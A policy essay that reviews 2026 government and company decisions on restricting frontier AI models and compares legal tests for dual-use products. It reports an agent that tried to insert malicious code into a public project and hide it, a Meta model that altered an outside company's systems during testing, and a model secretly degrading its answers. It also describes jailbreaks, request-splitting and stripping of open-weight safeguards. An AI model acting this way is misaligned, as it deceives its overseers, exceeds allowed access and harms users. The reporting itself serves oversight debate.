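Duball reported on September 30 that six companies had signed a further voluntary pact based on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Londono (2026) welcomes the pact as a path to self-regulation that leaves other questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

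| Date (2026) | Decision | Who decided | Stated ground | Who had access | Nearest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Limited release of Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Hacking ability, safeguards not ready | About 50 organisations at first | II |
| June 2 | Order on voluntary early access | President | Cyber capability | Government, then trusted partners | II, before any general release |
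| June 9 | Release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards | Public (Fable), vetted partners (Mythos) | V and II |
| June 12 | Export controls on both | Commerce Department | National security, no details | No customers, in practice | Emergency order in I |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI, at White House request | Security concerns | About 20 organisations | II |
| June 30 | Controls lifted | Commerce Department | Anthropic's commitments | Public (Fable), vetted partners (Mythos) | V and II |
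| July 9 | General release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, after White House clearance | Testing and talks | Public | V |
| August | Framework completed | White House | Secret cyber threshold | Government, then trusted partners | II, before any general release |

### What the decisions turned on

Having an accepted use did not protect any of these models. During early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to convert a huge body of code in a day, a job it expected to take a team more than two months. Under the Schedule I test, one use like that would have ruled out a research-only order, but in June it made no difference. The companies and officials considered how much damage the model could do and whether the safeguards would stop the wrong person from doing it.

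A few decisions over four months, one of them against a company already fighting the Defense Department in court, don't establish a settled principle. But Anthropic and the government both treated capability and safeguards as the relevant questions, even though they were often at odds.

Accepted use did matter for individual activities. The security company Cycode, a customer of Anthropic, describes two categories of activity that Claude's cyber safeguards block. Anthropic blocks everybody from activities with little or no legitimate defensive use, such as writing ransomware. Verified customers can get permission for activities with clear defensive uses, such as exploiting a flaw to test it. Applying the accepted-use finding to activities instead of whole models avoids the problem of Splicer Plus, the hypothetical virus-design model with added office software, because a model's skill with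 spreadsheets doesn't make ransomware acceptable.

It is harder to settle how safe a supervised model has to be. Doctors use fentanyl even though some patients overdose, so accepted safety under supervision can't mean that nothing ever goes wrong. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a frontier model. That argument is persuasive if the Amazon technique was as minor as Anthropic claims.

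Anthropic is drafting a scale for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
2. how many different offensive tasks it works for;
3. how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
4. how easily other people could find it.

The first criterion is effectively uplift, and it should come before the others. Anthropic describes the Amazon technique as mostly asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which probably scores high for ease. If officials added up the four scores, an easy technique that gave an attacker nothing new could look moderately serious.

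### Credentials in place of a prescription

A classifier has only the text of a request, which is often not enough to tell legitimate use from misuse. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might a person trying to make a virus that evades immunity. An attacker can also take a request that any model would refuse and split it into ordinary-looking questions like this one.

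Wybitul's proposed system checks the person as well as the text:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk.
2. The developer sets a credential for each category. Basic biology needs none, laboratory protocols for gene editing need an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model writes an answer, the system detects which category it belongs to.
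4. If the user lacks the credential, the system refuses or, in doubtful cases, answers and keeps a closer record.

The identity check corresponds to registration with the DEA, and the certificate serves partly the same purpose as a medical licence. Wybitul estimates that identity checks cost under $2 per user and that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries, though biologists would bear nearly all of that burden.

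The best argument for the system is that if the developer asks for credentials only when a model would otherwise refuse a request, honest users lose nothing and some of them get an answer. The public is no worse off as long as the checks keep attackers out. But a certificate shows a person's identity and training, not their intentions, so a malicious virologist would pass. Nobody has tested the full system, and Wybitul acknowledges that it creates surveillance risks and could exclude researchers in countries without the right certificates.

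### Who is the doctor?

Anthropic now runs a similar scheme for security work, the Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October 2026. The program has three levels, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and individuals can apply only for Defense. Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and attest that they have certain security controls, and Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every new organisation in depth with the US government. It considers the risk that a customer will divert the capability to someone else, and it can narrow or withdraw access later.

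Anthropic's approval of organisations closely resembles registration but only weakly resembles prescribing. A doctor decides whether a particular patient should have a particular drug, and at what dose. Anthropic approves an organisation once, and the organisation's administrators choose the users. Each user then decides what to ask, so a security engineer acts as both doctor and patient. The classifiers still judge individual requests, but they cannot find out whether a customer has permission to attack the system in question.

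Managed services come closer to medical supervision. An approved firm's staff can use the model on a client's systems, but the client sees only the finished product, such as a report or repaired code, and not the model's raw output. Similarly, a hospital nurse injects a drug that the patient never handles. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that clients would operate themselves.

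Doctors also don't normally work for the company that makes the drugs they prescribe, whereas Anthropic employs the reviewers who approve its customers and earns money from those customers. *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes another hazard of giving the seller this role. Anthropic initially had Fable 5 secretly give degraded answers to some questions about building AI models, much as a pharmacist might secretly dilute prescriptions. It reversed the policy after users objected.

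### Records and quotas

An AI developer's record can be more detailed than a pharmacy's. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, so it can read what a customer asked and what the model answered, while a pharmacy's record ends when the patient leaves with the pills. However, some organisations are exempt from data retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. Thirty days may also be too short for an investigation if an attacker waits several months before using what the model found.

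Nothing in these releases resembles DEA's production quotas. Anthropic limits how much its subscribers can use the models, but those limits reflect capacity and price. A safety quota would probably do more harm than good in cybersecurity. Defenders have to scan whole systems and repair thousands of flaws, while an attacker may need only one, so a cap on volume would hurt defenders first. Strict security for the model weights matters far more than a quota, because a thief who copied them could use the model without supervision.

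Unlike a drug, an AI model can take harmful actions that its user didn't ask for, and supervision has to guard against them. The British institute reported that an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and then to hide what it had done. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had altered an outside company's systems during a security test, after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes both incidents. The incidents weaken the case for Schedule I as well as for Schedule II, because research-only access makes the public safer only if the laboratory can contain the model.

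### Open weights

All of this supervision depends on a company controlling access to the model, and no company controls access to an open-weight model that a user has downloaded. The user can remove its built-in safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy describes a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The method it gave may not have been workable, but no company would be able to block the answer if a more capable model gave one that was.

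The August framework reportedly exempts these models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption after the White House meeting. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes it as covering models from US companies, while MacCarthy thinks it also covers Chinese ones. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a trade group for smaller technology companies.

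Businesses can adapt open models cheaply, and these models give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. If they are well behind the frontier, reviewing them may add little. But the exemption covers them because their weights are open, not because they are weak. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the model that escaped during testing, and that alone could exempt it from review. The government would then review models that a developer can withdraw but not open models, which nobody can withdraw once their weights are published.

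MacCarthy wants the review to cover open models and the government to ban any that fail. He argues that a ban could work because most people download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and US law can reach the companies that provide these services. A ban would probably keep a model away from ordinary businesses, but it would not stop a determined attacker who already had a copy. MacCarthy accepts that stopping offshore use would require cooperation with other countries, especially China.

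He also argues that open models are not especially prone to losing their safeguards, since customers can sometimes remove them from closed models by retraining. This is less convincing, because the developer of a closed model can inspect the retraining and shut it down. Cloud companies could supervise open models on their own servers, much as pharmacies supervise drugs, but not on a customer's servers. For a dangerous open-weight model, the realistic choice is whether to allow publication, so there is no workable equivalent of Schedule II.

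### Licensing in practice

The progressive Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute agree about what happened in the summer. The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime without authority from Congress, though no single step did. It treats the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, including OpenAI two weeks later. That is a plausible reading of OpenAI's cooperation, although the company called its decision voluntary.

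The Center accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries mainly that secret rules allow favouritism. For example, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. The Center wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

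The Cato Institute dislikes FDA-style approval for AI because it expects the process to be slow and open to political abuse, but it considers the informal system worse. The FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Under the informal system, nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell, or what would have made it safe enough. *Leviathan Waking* draws the same contrast. When the FDA refuses a drug, it must rely on reasons listed in its statute and explain them in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to a court.

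Third Way, a centrist think tank, draws the opposite lesson about vetting. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory review of every frontier model before public release, with early access for trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. Sexton points out that the Fable 5 order followed a tip from another company rather than a systematic evaluation, and doubts that a similar report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have had the same result. A developer can also withdraw from a voluntary review. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year.

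The proposal is better than the improvised approach of that summer, if the reviewers can keep up. Sexton admits that the FDA can take years to act while AI companies release models every few months, and that a future White House could abuse a formal power too. The central question, whether a model is safe to release, is incomplete because it leaves out what the public loses when a model is withheld. The answer can also depend on the version and the user, as it did for one underlying model in June.

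Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Copying DEA's emergency power would provide only part of such a process, because DEA must publish its reasons for a temporary order but courts cannot review the order.

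## Tests that other laws and bills use for things with lawful and dangerous uses

If Congress wants a statutory process for blocking unsafe models, it could start from the rules lawmakers have long written for other things that are both useful and dangerous, instead of the three Schedule I findings. Legitimate use is decisive under some of these rules and irrelevant under others. Mentor, the hypothetical tutor with dangerous knowledge of viruses, is a convenient test case for them.

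### Chemical weapons and drug ingredients

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that nearly every country has joined, has three schedules of its own, of which Schedule 1 is the strictest. When governments consider adding a chemical to Schedule 1, they must take three criteria into account:

1. whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon;
2. whether it otherwise poses a high risk because of its toxicity, its close resemblance to a listed chemical or its role in the last step of making one;
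3. whether it has "little or no use" for purposes the treaty allows.

Governments only have to consider the "little or no use" criterion, so unlike the similar accepted-use finding in US drug law, it doesn't stop them from listing a chemical that has a good use. Mechlorethamine, a form of nitrogen mustard, is in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention and is also an FDA-approved cancer drug. The treaty lets countries make Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes in strictly limited amounts, and no country may hold more than one tonne of them in total.

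The extent of lawful trade also helps decide between the lower schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use it in large quantities to make plastics, so it is in Schedule 3. Governments must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors may visit the larger ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans chemicals by purpose, whether or not they are on its schedules. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Chlorine is not on the schedules because waterworks depend on it, but an air force that drops it on a town has used a chemical weapon.

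Mentor would probably go in Schedule 3 because so many people use it lawfully. Its developer would have to declare it and admit inspectors. Schools could keep it, but anyone who used it to make a weapon would break the purpose ban. Adding office software to a virus-design tool would not automatically move the tool out of Schedule 1, because lawful use is only one of the criteria.

But the treaty depends heavily on quantity. An inspector who finds fifty tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient at a small dye works can infer that something is wrong. A single good answer from Mentor might be enough for an attacker, and it would look like any other answer in the usage figures. The purpose ban also applies only once somebody has a forbidden purpose, which is late to intervene if the weapon is a virus.

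The CSA's test for drug ingredients does not depend on how useful they are. A "List I" chemical is one that people use to make controlled drugs illegally and that is important to making them. A "List II" chemical only has to meet the first condition. Acetone, which is in nail-polish remover, is on List II. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people can turn into methamphetamine, is on List I despite its value to people with colds.

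The controls are correspondingly light. Sellers must keep records, identify their customers and report suspicious orders, such as those involving an extraordinary quantity or an unusual method of payment. Distributors of List I chemicals generally have to register with the DEA. It is a crime to sell a listed chemical while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that the buyer will use it to make illegal drugs. Since 2006, shops have had to keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter, check each buyer's identity and sell each customer no more than 3.6 grams a day.

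Under a rule like this, Mentor would stay on sale, but its developer would have to know who its customers were and report the alarming ones. Of the established rules, this one suits a hosted general-purpose model best. One weakness is that the lists cover chemicals that people already use illegally, so an unreleased model with no record of misuse would again not be covered. Another is that buyers learn to stay under the limits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2013 that discoveries of methamphetamine laboratories had fallen after the controls began but rose again after 2007, partly because cooks sent many people to buy small amounts. An attacker can similarly split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions.

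### Video recorders and tools for breaking copy protection

Universal and Disney sued Sony because people used its Betamax recorder to copy television programmes. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. The Court held that selling copying equipment does not make a company liable for its customers' infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was such a use, and the Court did not require lawful copying to outweigh unlawful copying.

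This is the test in American law most similar to the accepted-use finding, but it is easier to pass. The product only has to be capable of the use, and no expert has to accept that use. A new product with no record can therefore pass, which avoids the problem unreleased models face under the drug test. Mentor would pass on its algebra use alone, and its developer would not be liable for what an attacker did with it.

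The Court had good reasons for this rule in copyright. If one infringing use could keep a product off the market, film studios would control the market for video recorders, in which they had no rights. The usual harm was also lost licence fees, which are far less serious than an epidemic. The Court stressed that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale. A developer who publishes weights is in a fairly similar position, but one who hosts a model is not, because it can read every request.

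The Court narrowed the protection in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. A company that distributes a product in order to promote infringement is liable even if the product has lawful uses. The justices disagreed about how much lawful use is "substantial". Justice Breyer thought roughly 10 percent, about the same share as in *Sony*, was enough, while Justice Ginsburg found the evidence of lawful use too weak.

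Congress had already written a stricter rule for tools that defeat digital locks, such as the encryption on a DVD. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids trafficking in a tool if any one of three things is true:

- someone "primarily designed or produced" it to get around the lock;
- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that;
- the seller knowingly markets it for that purpose.

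Mentor would pass all three parts. Nobody designed it to make viruses, tutoring is a commercially significant use, and its developer advertises it for algebra. The rule would catch a model like WormGPT, which its sellers advertised to criminals in 2023, and probably DeepNude, the app that undresses people in photographs. So it works much better against narrow tools built for harm than against dangerous skills that nobody meant to create. Many of the skills that worry people in frontier models seem to be of this second kind, because they emerged from general training.

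Unlike the drug test, Section 1201 covers any "component, or part thereof". In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), a company argued that its DVD software had lawful functions, but a federal court in California said that part of the program existed solely to break the encryption. The same reasoning would cover the virus-design part of Splicer Plus, whatever else the package included. If Mentor kept its virology in a removable module, a court could perhaps treat the module as a part too. If the knowledge is spread through billions of weights, there is no separate part for a court to identify, so whether this reasoning applies to a model depends on how the developer built it.

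### Drug approval

The FDA approves a medicine for specific uses. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company must show that the drug is safe, and provide substantial evidence that it works, under the conditions of use in its proposed label. Doctors may then prescribe it for other uses, which is called off-label use.

Mentor's developer would apply with tutoring as the intended use and run trials in schools. If the agency approved it, nearly everything else people did with Mentor, from programming to virology, would be off-label. The label would control what the company could advertise but would do very little to restrict how the public used Mentor.

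Approval takes more work than the accepted-use finding, and it also involves weighing a drug's benefits against its risks, where the FDA can take misuse into account. In 2017 the agency asked the maker of Opana ER, an opioid painkiller, to withdraw the drug because people were injecting it, and the company did so. The Schedule I test could not have removed Opana ER, because the drug had an accepted medical use throughout.

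*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, examines whether FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on the product passing a minimum set of experiments, and they find the fit weak for several reasons. The product is hard to define because developers keep changing a model and other companies build on it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. The risks may spread from one person or system to another, so a trial on consenting users would miss them. Responsibility is also divided, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it.

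Carpenter and Ezell do not treat these objections to copying the FDA as fatal. They expect that better tests and experience with milder forms of AI regulation could reduce some of the difficulties. The division of responsibility among companies seems the easiest to address, since a law can assign duties to each one. The lack of probabilities is a harder problem, because an AI regulator would ideally act before any harm occurred, whereas Opana ER's regulators could count infections among people who injected the drug.

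### The European Union's duties for powerful models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows general-purpose models on the market but puts extra duties on the most powerful ones. A model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The developer may argue that its model is an exception.

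Developers of these models must:

- test them, including by simulating attacks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models with published weights aren't exempt from these duties, whereas the White House's August framework reportedly excludes open models.

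When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it considers the number of users, and it presumes a high impact on the market if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Wide use, even if legitimate, therefore counts in favour of designation, whereas under the drug test it would be evidence of an accepted use and would help keep the model out of Schedule I.

Mentor would almost certainly count as having systemic risk. It would stay on sale while its developer tested and reduced the virus risk, and the Commission could intervene if the measures were inadequate. The computing threshold is crude, and a distilled model might fall below it. But this approach avoids the all-or-nothing result of asking whether a use exists.

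### The FRONTIER Act and a duty of care

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal version in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four co-sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to committee on July 23. In that version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

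- gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

Fixed numbers are better than DEA's undefined standard of "high" potential for abuse. The single-incident rule excludes romance scams, no matter how many victims they have in total.

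The bill also partly sets a baseline for uplift. It excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer therefore could not claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Elsewhere, though, the definition counts only help that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's downloadable model makes the help public. It would be better for Congress to settle this question than to leave it to a court.

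Licensed private evaluators would check whether the largest developers' safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The House text defines these as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Under this test, any benefit can count, even if nobody has accepted the use, but no benefit automatically outweighs the risk.

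The definition is still flawed because it doesn't seem to require every safeguard that is worth its cost. Suppose Mentor brings $50 billion a year in benefits and has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the benefits outweigh the risk and Mentor passes. Now suppose a filter would cut the chance to 0.2 percent and cost $1 billion a year in lost benefits. The filter would prevent $8 billion of expected harm a year, far more than it costs, but Mentor passes without it. A milder form of the bundling problem therefore remains, because the more useful a model is in general, the more danger its developer may leave in place.

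Officials could close this gap by setting minimum rules for developers' safety plans, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the bill's rulemaking power as narrow.

A duty of care would handle the filter better. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted such a duty for AI companies, along with a power to block unsafe models. In ordinary negligence law, judges often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution with burden *B* when

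B < P × L

where *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* its size. For a precaution that only reduces the probability, *P* is the reduction. The filter's burden is $1 billion and it prevents 0.8 percent × $1 trillion, or $8 billion, so Mentor's developer would have to install it. This test asks whether the next safeguard is worth having, and the tutoring counts only to the extent that the safeguard would interfere with it. Its weakness is timing, since courts usually apply negligence law after the harm. A company facing a trillion-dollar judgment would simply go bankrupt.

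The FRONTIER Act would also give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The definition of that risk does not mention benefits, so the benefits to Mentor's pupils would not count in an emergency. A narrower House proposal from the same week would create a similar power to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

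Trahan has since revised her bill without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals now before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. The new version also leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, as the newsletter Policy Gradients explained.

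### Approval, federal standards or a court order

The other two proposals would give the government a larger role. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

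Under a licensing requirement, Mentor would stay off the market until the regulator approved it. The requirement determines only who has to wait for approval. Whether Mentor's tutoring could help its application would depend on the standard for approval, and a regulator could use anything from the EU's list of duties to the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and would require models to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs describes an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety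 Legislation* (2026).

If the standards limited how much a model could help a novice grow a virus, Mentor would fail, however popular it was with teachers. Its developer could release it after adding effective safeguards. This resembles what happened with Fable 5 in June, except that the developer would know the standard in advance. The draft would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, a power that drug scheduling doesn't include. Most of the draft would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time given how often AI models are released, but the emergency power would begin almost immediately.

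Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, puts the burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

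Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Commerce would be in a much weaker position than DEA, whose findings of fact stand in court if substantial evidence supports them.

The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. That includes harm to Mentor's pupils, though their interest alone wouldn't prevent an order. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. The judge would hear about some of that harm anyway through the government's evidence of imminent danger. Still, a court deciding on an ordinary injunction weighs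 hardship on both sides, and it is hard to see why this statute should mention only one.

Mentor would probably survive because, although it is foreseeable that somebody will one day misuse it, "imminent" is difficult to prove about a rare catastrophe when nobody has identified an attacker. If a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an epidemic, there is no particular week in which the epidemic is about to happen. The word fits an escaped model or a cyberattack in progress much better. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the criticism by promising to revise the language that would override state laws. Hashim adds that the company suggested future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints.

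Judging by their texts or published summaries, none of these AI proposals includes a test for whether a model has an accepted use. The July FRONTIER Act weighs expected benefits, and Anthropic's draft has the court consider the harm an order would cause. The rest focus on danger and what the developer has done about it.

| Rule | What decides the case | Effect of legitimate use | Likely result for Mentor |
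|---|---|---|---|
| CSA Schedule I | Three findings | One accepted medical use defeats the test | Cannot be barred |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Weapon history, risk, extent of lawful use | One consideration among several | On sale, with declarations and inspections |
| CSA chemical lists | Illegal use and importance to it | None | On sale, with identity checks and reports |
| *Sony* | Capacity for substantial lawful use | Complete defence | On sale, no liability |
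| Section 1201 | Design, other uses, marketing | Defeats one of three grounds | On sale, unless the virus skill is a separate part |
| Drug approval | Benefits and risks of the labelled use | The company must prove it | Approved for tutoring, used for everything |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities and impact | Wide use can bring more duties | On sale, with safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Benefits against catastrophic risk | Weighed | Depends on the estimates |
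| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Depends on the approval standard | Off sale until approved |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Federal safety standards | No defence to failing them | Off sale until safeguards work |
| Anthropic's draft | Proof of imminent mass harm | The court considers users' losses | Probably on sale |

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI companies rather than models, because models change quickly and their dangers are hard to define. Lawmakers could, for example, require any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research to have sound safety practices across all its work, much as bank supervisors examine a whole bank rather than approve each loan.

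Rules for the whole company have several advantages. They can cover the theft of weights, models in internal use and the combined danger of two models that look harmless separately. A company also can't escape them by renaming a model or releasing a slightly smaller one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), offers some indirect support. He argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. If he is right, how dangerous a model is depends in large part on the developer's conduct.

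But spending is an imperfect guide to danger. A small company can distil a larger one's model, or strip the safeguards from open weights, for a tiny fraction of $1 billion. A threshold can also miss a rich company. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A laboratory that raised several billion dollars from investors and sold nothing would fall outside the definition, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

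The more basic reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan is that a well-run company will sometimes build a dangerous model. Their argument is a good reason to start with the developer, but somebody still has to decide whether the company may deploy that model, and good procedures don't settle that. In practice the two approaches can be combined. Under the July text, stricter duties apply to very large developers, whose affiliates are counted so that they can't avoid the duties by splitting up, and evaluators then judge whether each model's benefits outweigh its risk.

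### Constitutional limits

Requiring permission before release may also conflict with the First Amendment, if a court treats a model as speech. American courts are deeply suspicious of laws that require a licence to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed such licensing only with strict safeguards. The censor must decide within a short fixed time, and to stop a film it must go to court and prove its case, where the court must rule promptly. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a dispute over newspaper racks, the Court struck down a permit system that gave an official unlimited discretion.

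It is uncertain whether court rulings on software as speech apply to AI models. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software because programmers use code to exchange ideas. People don't read model weights that way. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against a website that offered a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A model that breaks into computers resembles that program, but a model that explains how to grow a virus is harder to classify because the danger comes from the information it gives the reader. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

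If courts did apply *Freedman*, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be at the greatest legal risk, because a model would stay off the market if the regulator didn't respond. Congress could reduce that risk with short deadlines and quick appeals. Anthropic's draft already follows the *Freedman* pattern by requiring the government to go to court and carry the burden of proof. This supports the design more than its critics acknowledge, although it doesn't justify a one-sided list of harms. The secret threshold in the White House framework would be difficult to defend if officials made the framework compulsory, because nobody could check whether they were applying the threshold consistently.

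Congress must also give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow when it hands them power. The courts have been lenient about this. In the leading example, the drug scheduling case *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple convicted of making a stimulant argued that Congress gave away too much power by letting the Attorney General schedule drugs temporarily. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the requirement of "an imminent hazard to the public safety", together with the factors the Attorney General had to consider, was specific enough. A phrase such as "serious and immediate danger" would probably survive too, especially with a list of factors attached.

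In *Touby*, the justices also accepted the rule that no court may review a temporary scheduling order, partly because a defendant can still challenge the order once prosecutors bring charges. An AI developer in that position would have to defy an order and risk a criminal conviction to find out whether it was lawful. An AI statute that borrowed DEA's emergency power would need to let the developer challenge an order in court while obeying it.
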